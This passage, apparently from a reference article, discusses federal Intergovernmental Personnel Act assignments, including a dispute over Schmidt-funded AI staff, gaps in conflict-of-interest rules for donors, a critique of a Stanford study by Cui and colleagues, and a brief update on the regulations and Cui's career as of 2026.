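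The AI staff in the Schmidt dispute are the hardest case. The science office was short of permanent staff, so without outside money it might well have had fewer people working on AI. But the conflict rules cover the interests of the assignee and the employer, not those of the employer's donors, such as Schmidt. The proposed reports would have the same gap, since they would name a senior assignee's home institution but not necessarily its funders. Requiring the institution to disclose who paid for each posting would address Grassley's concern more directly. The inspectors' cases described above involve employers and do not show a donor steering policy, though such a case would be hard to find without a public list.

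Cui and colleagues count and describe assignments but do not measure whether they improve agencies' work. They criticise contracts and research agreements for letting the government avoid fixing its staffing problems, but assignments also let it do so, and they admit that assignments cannot change the workforce as a whole. They also have some ties to their subject, since Karlan and Athey are Stanford colleagues and the SIEPR brief's list of successful assignments includes Ho's own research with the IRS.

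### Since 2025

The regulations that allow these postings were still in force in June 2026, according to *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) in the eCFR, the online version of the federal rulebook. The regulations do not show how many assignments agencies have made since the workforce cuts of early 2025.

Knight-Hennessy Scholars still listed Cui as a law student in March 2026, the year after his class graduated. The latest firm record of his career is Stanford Law School's honours list of August 2025, which does not mention a job after graduation.
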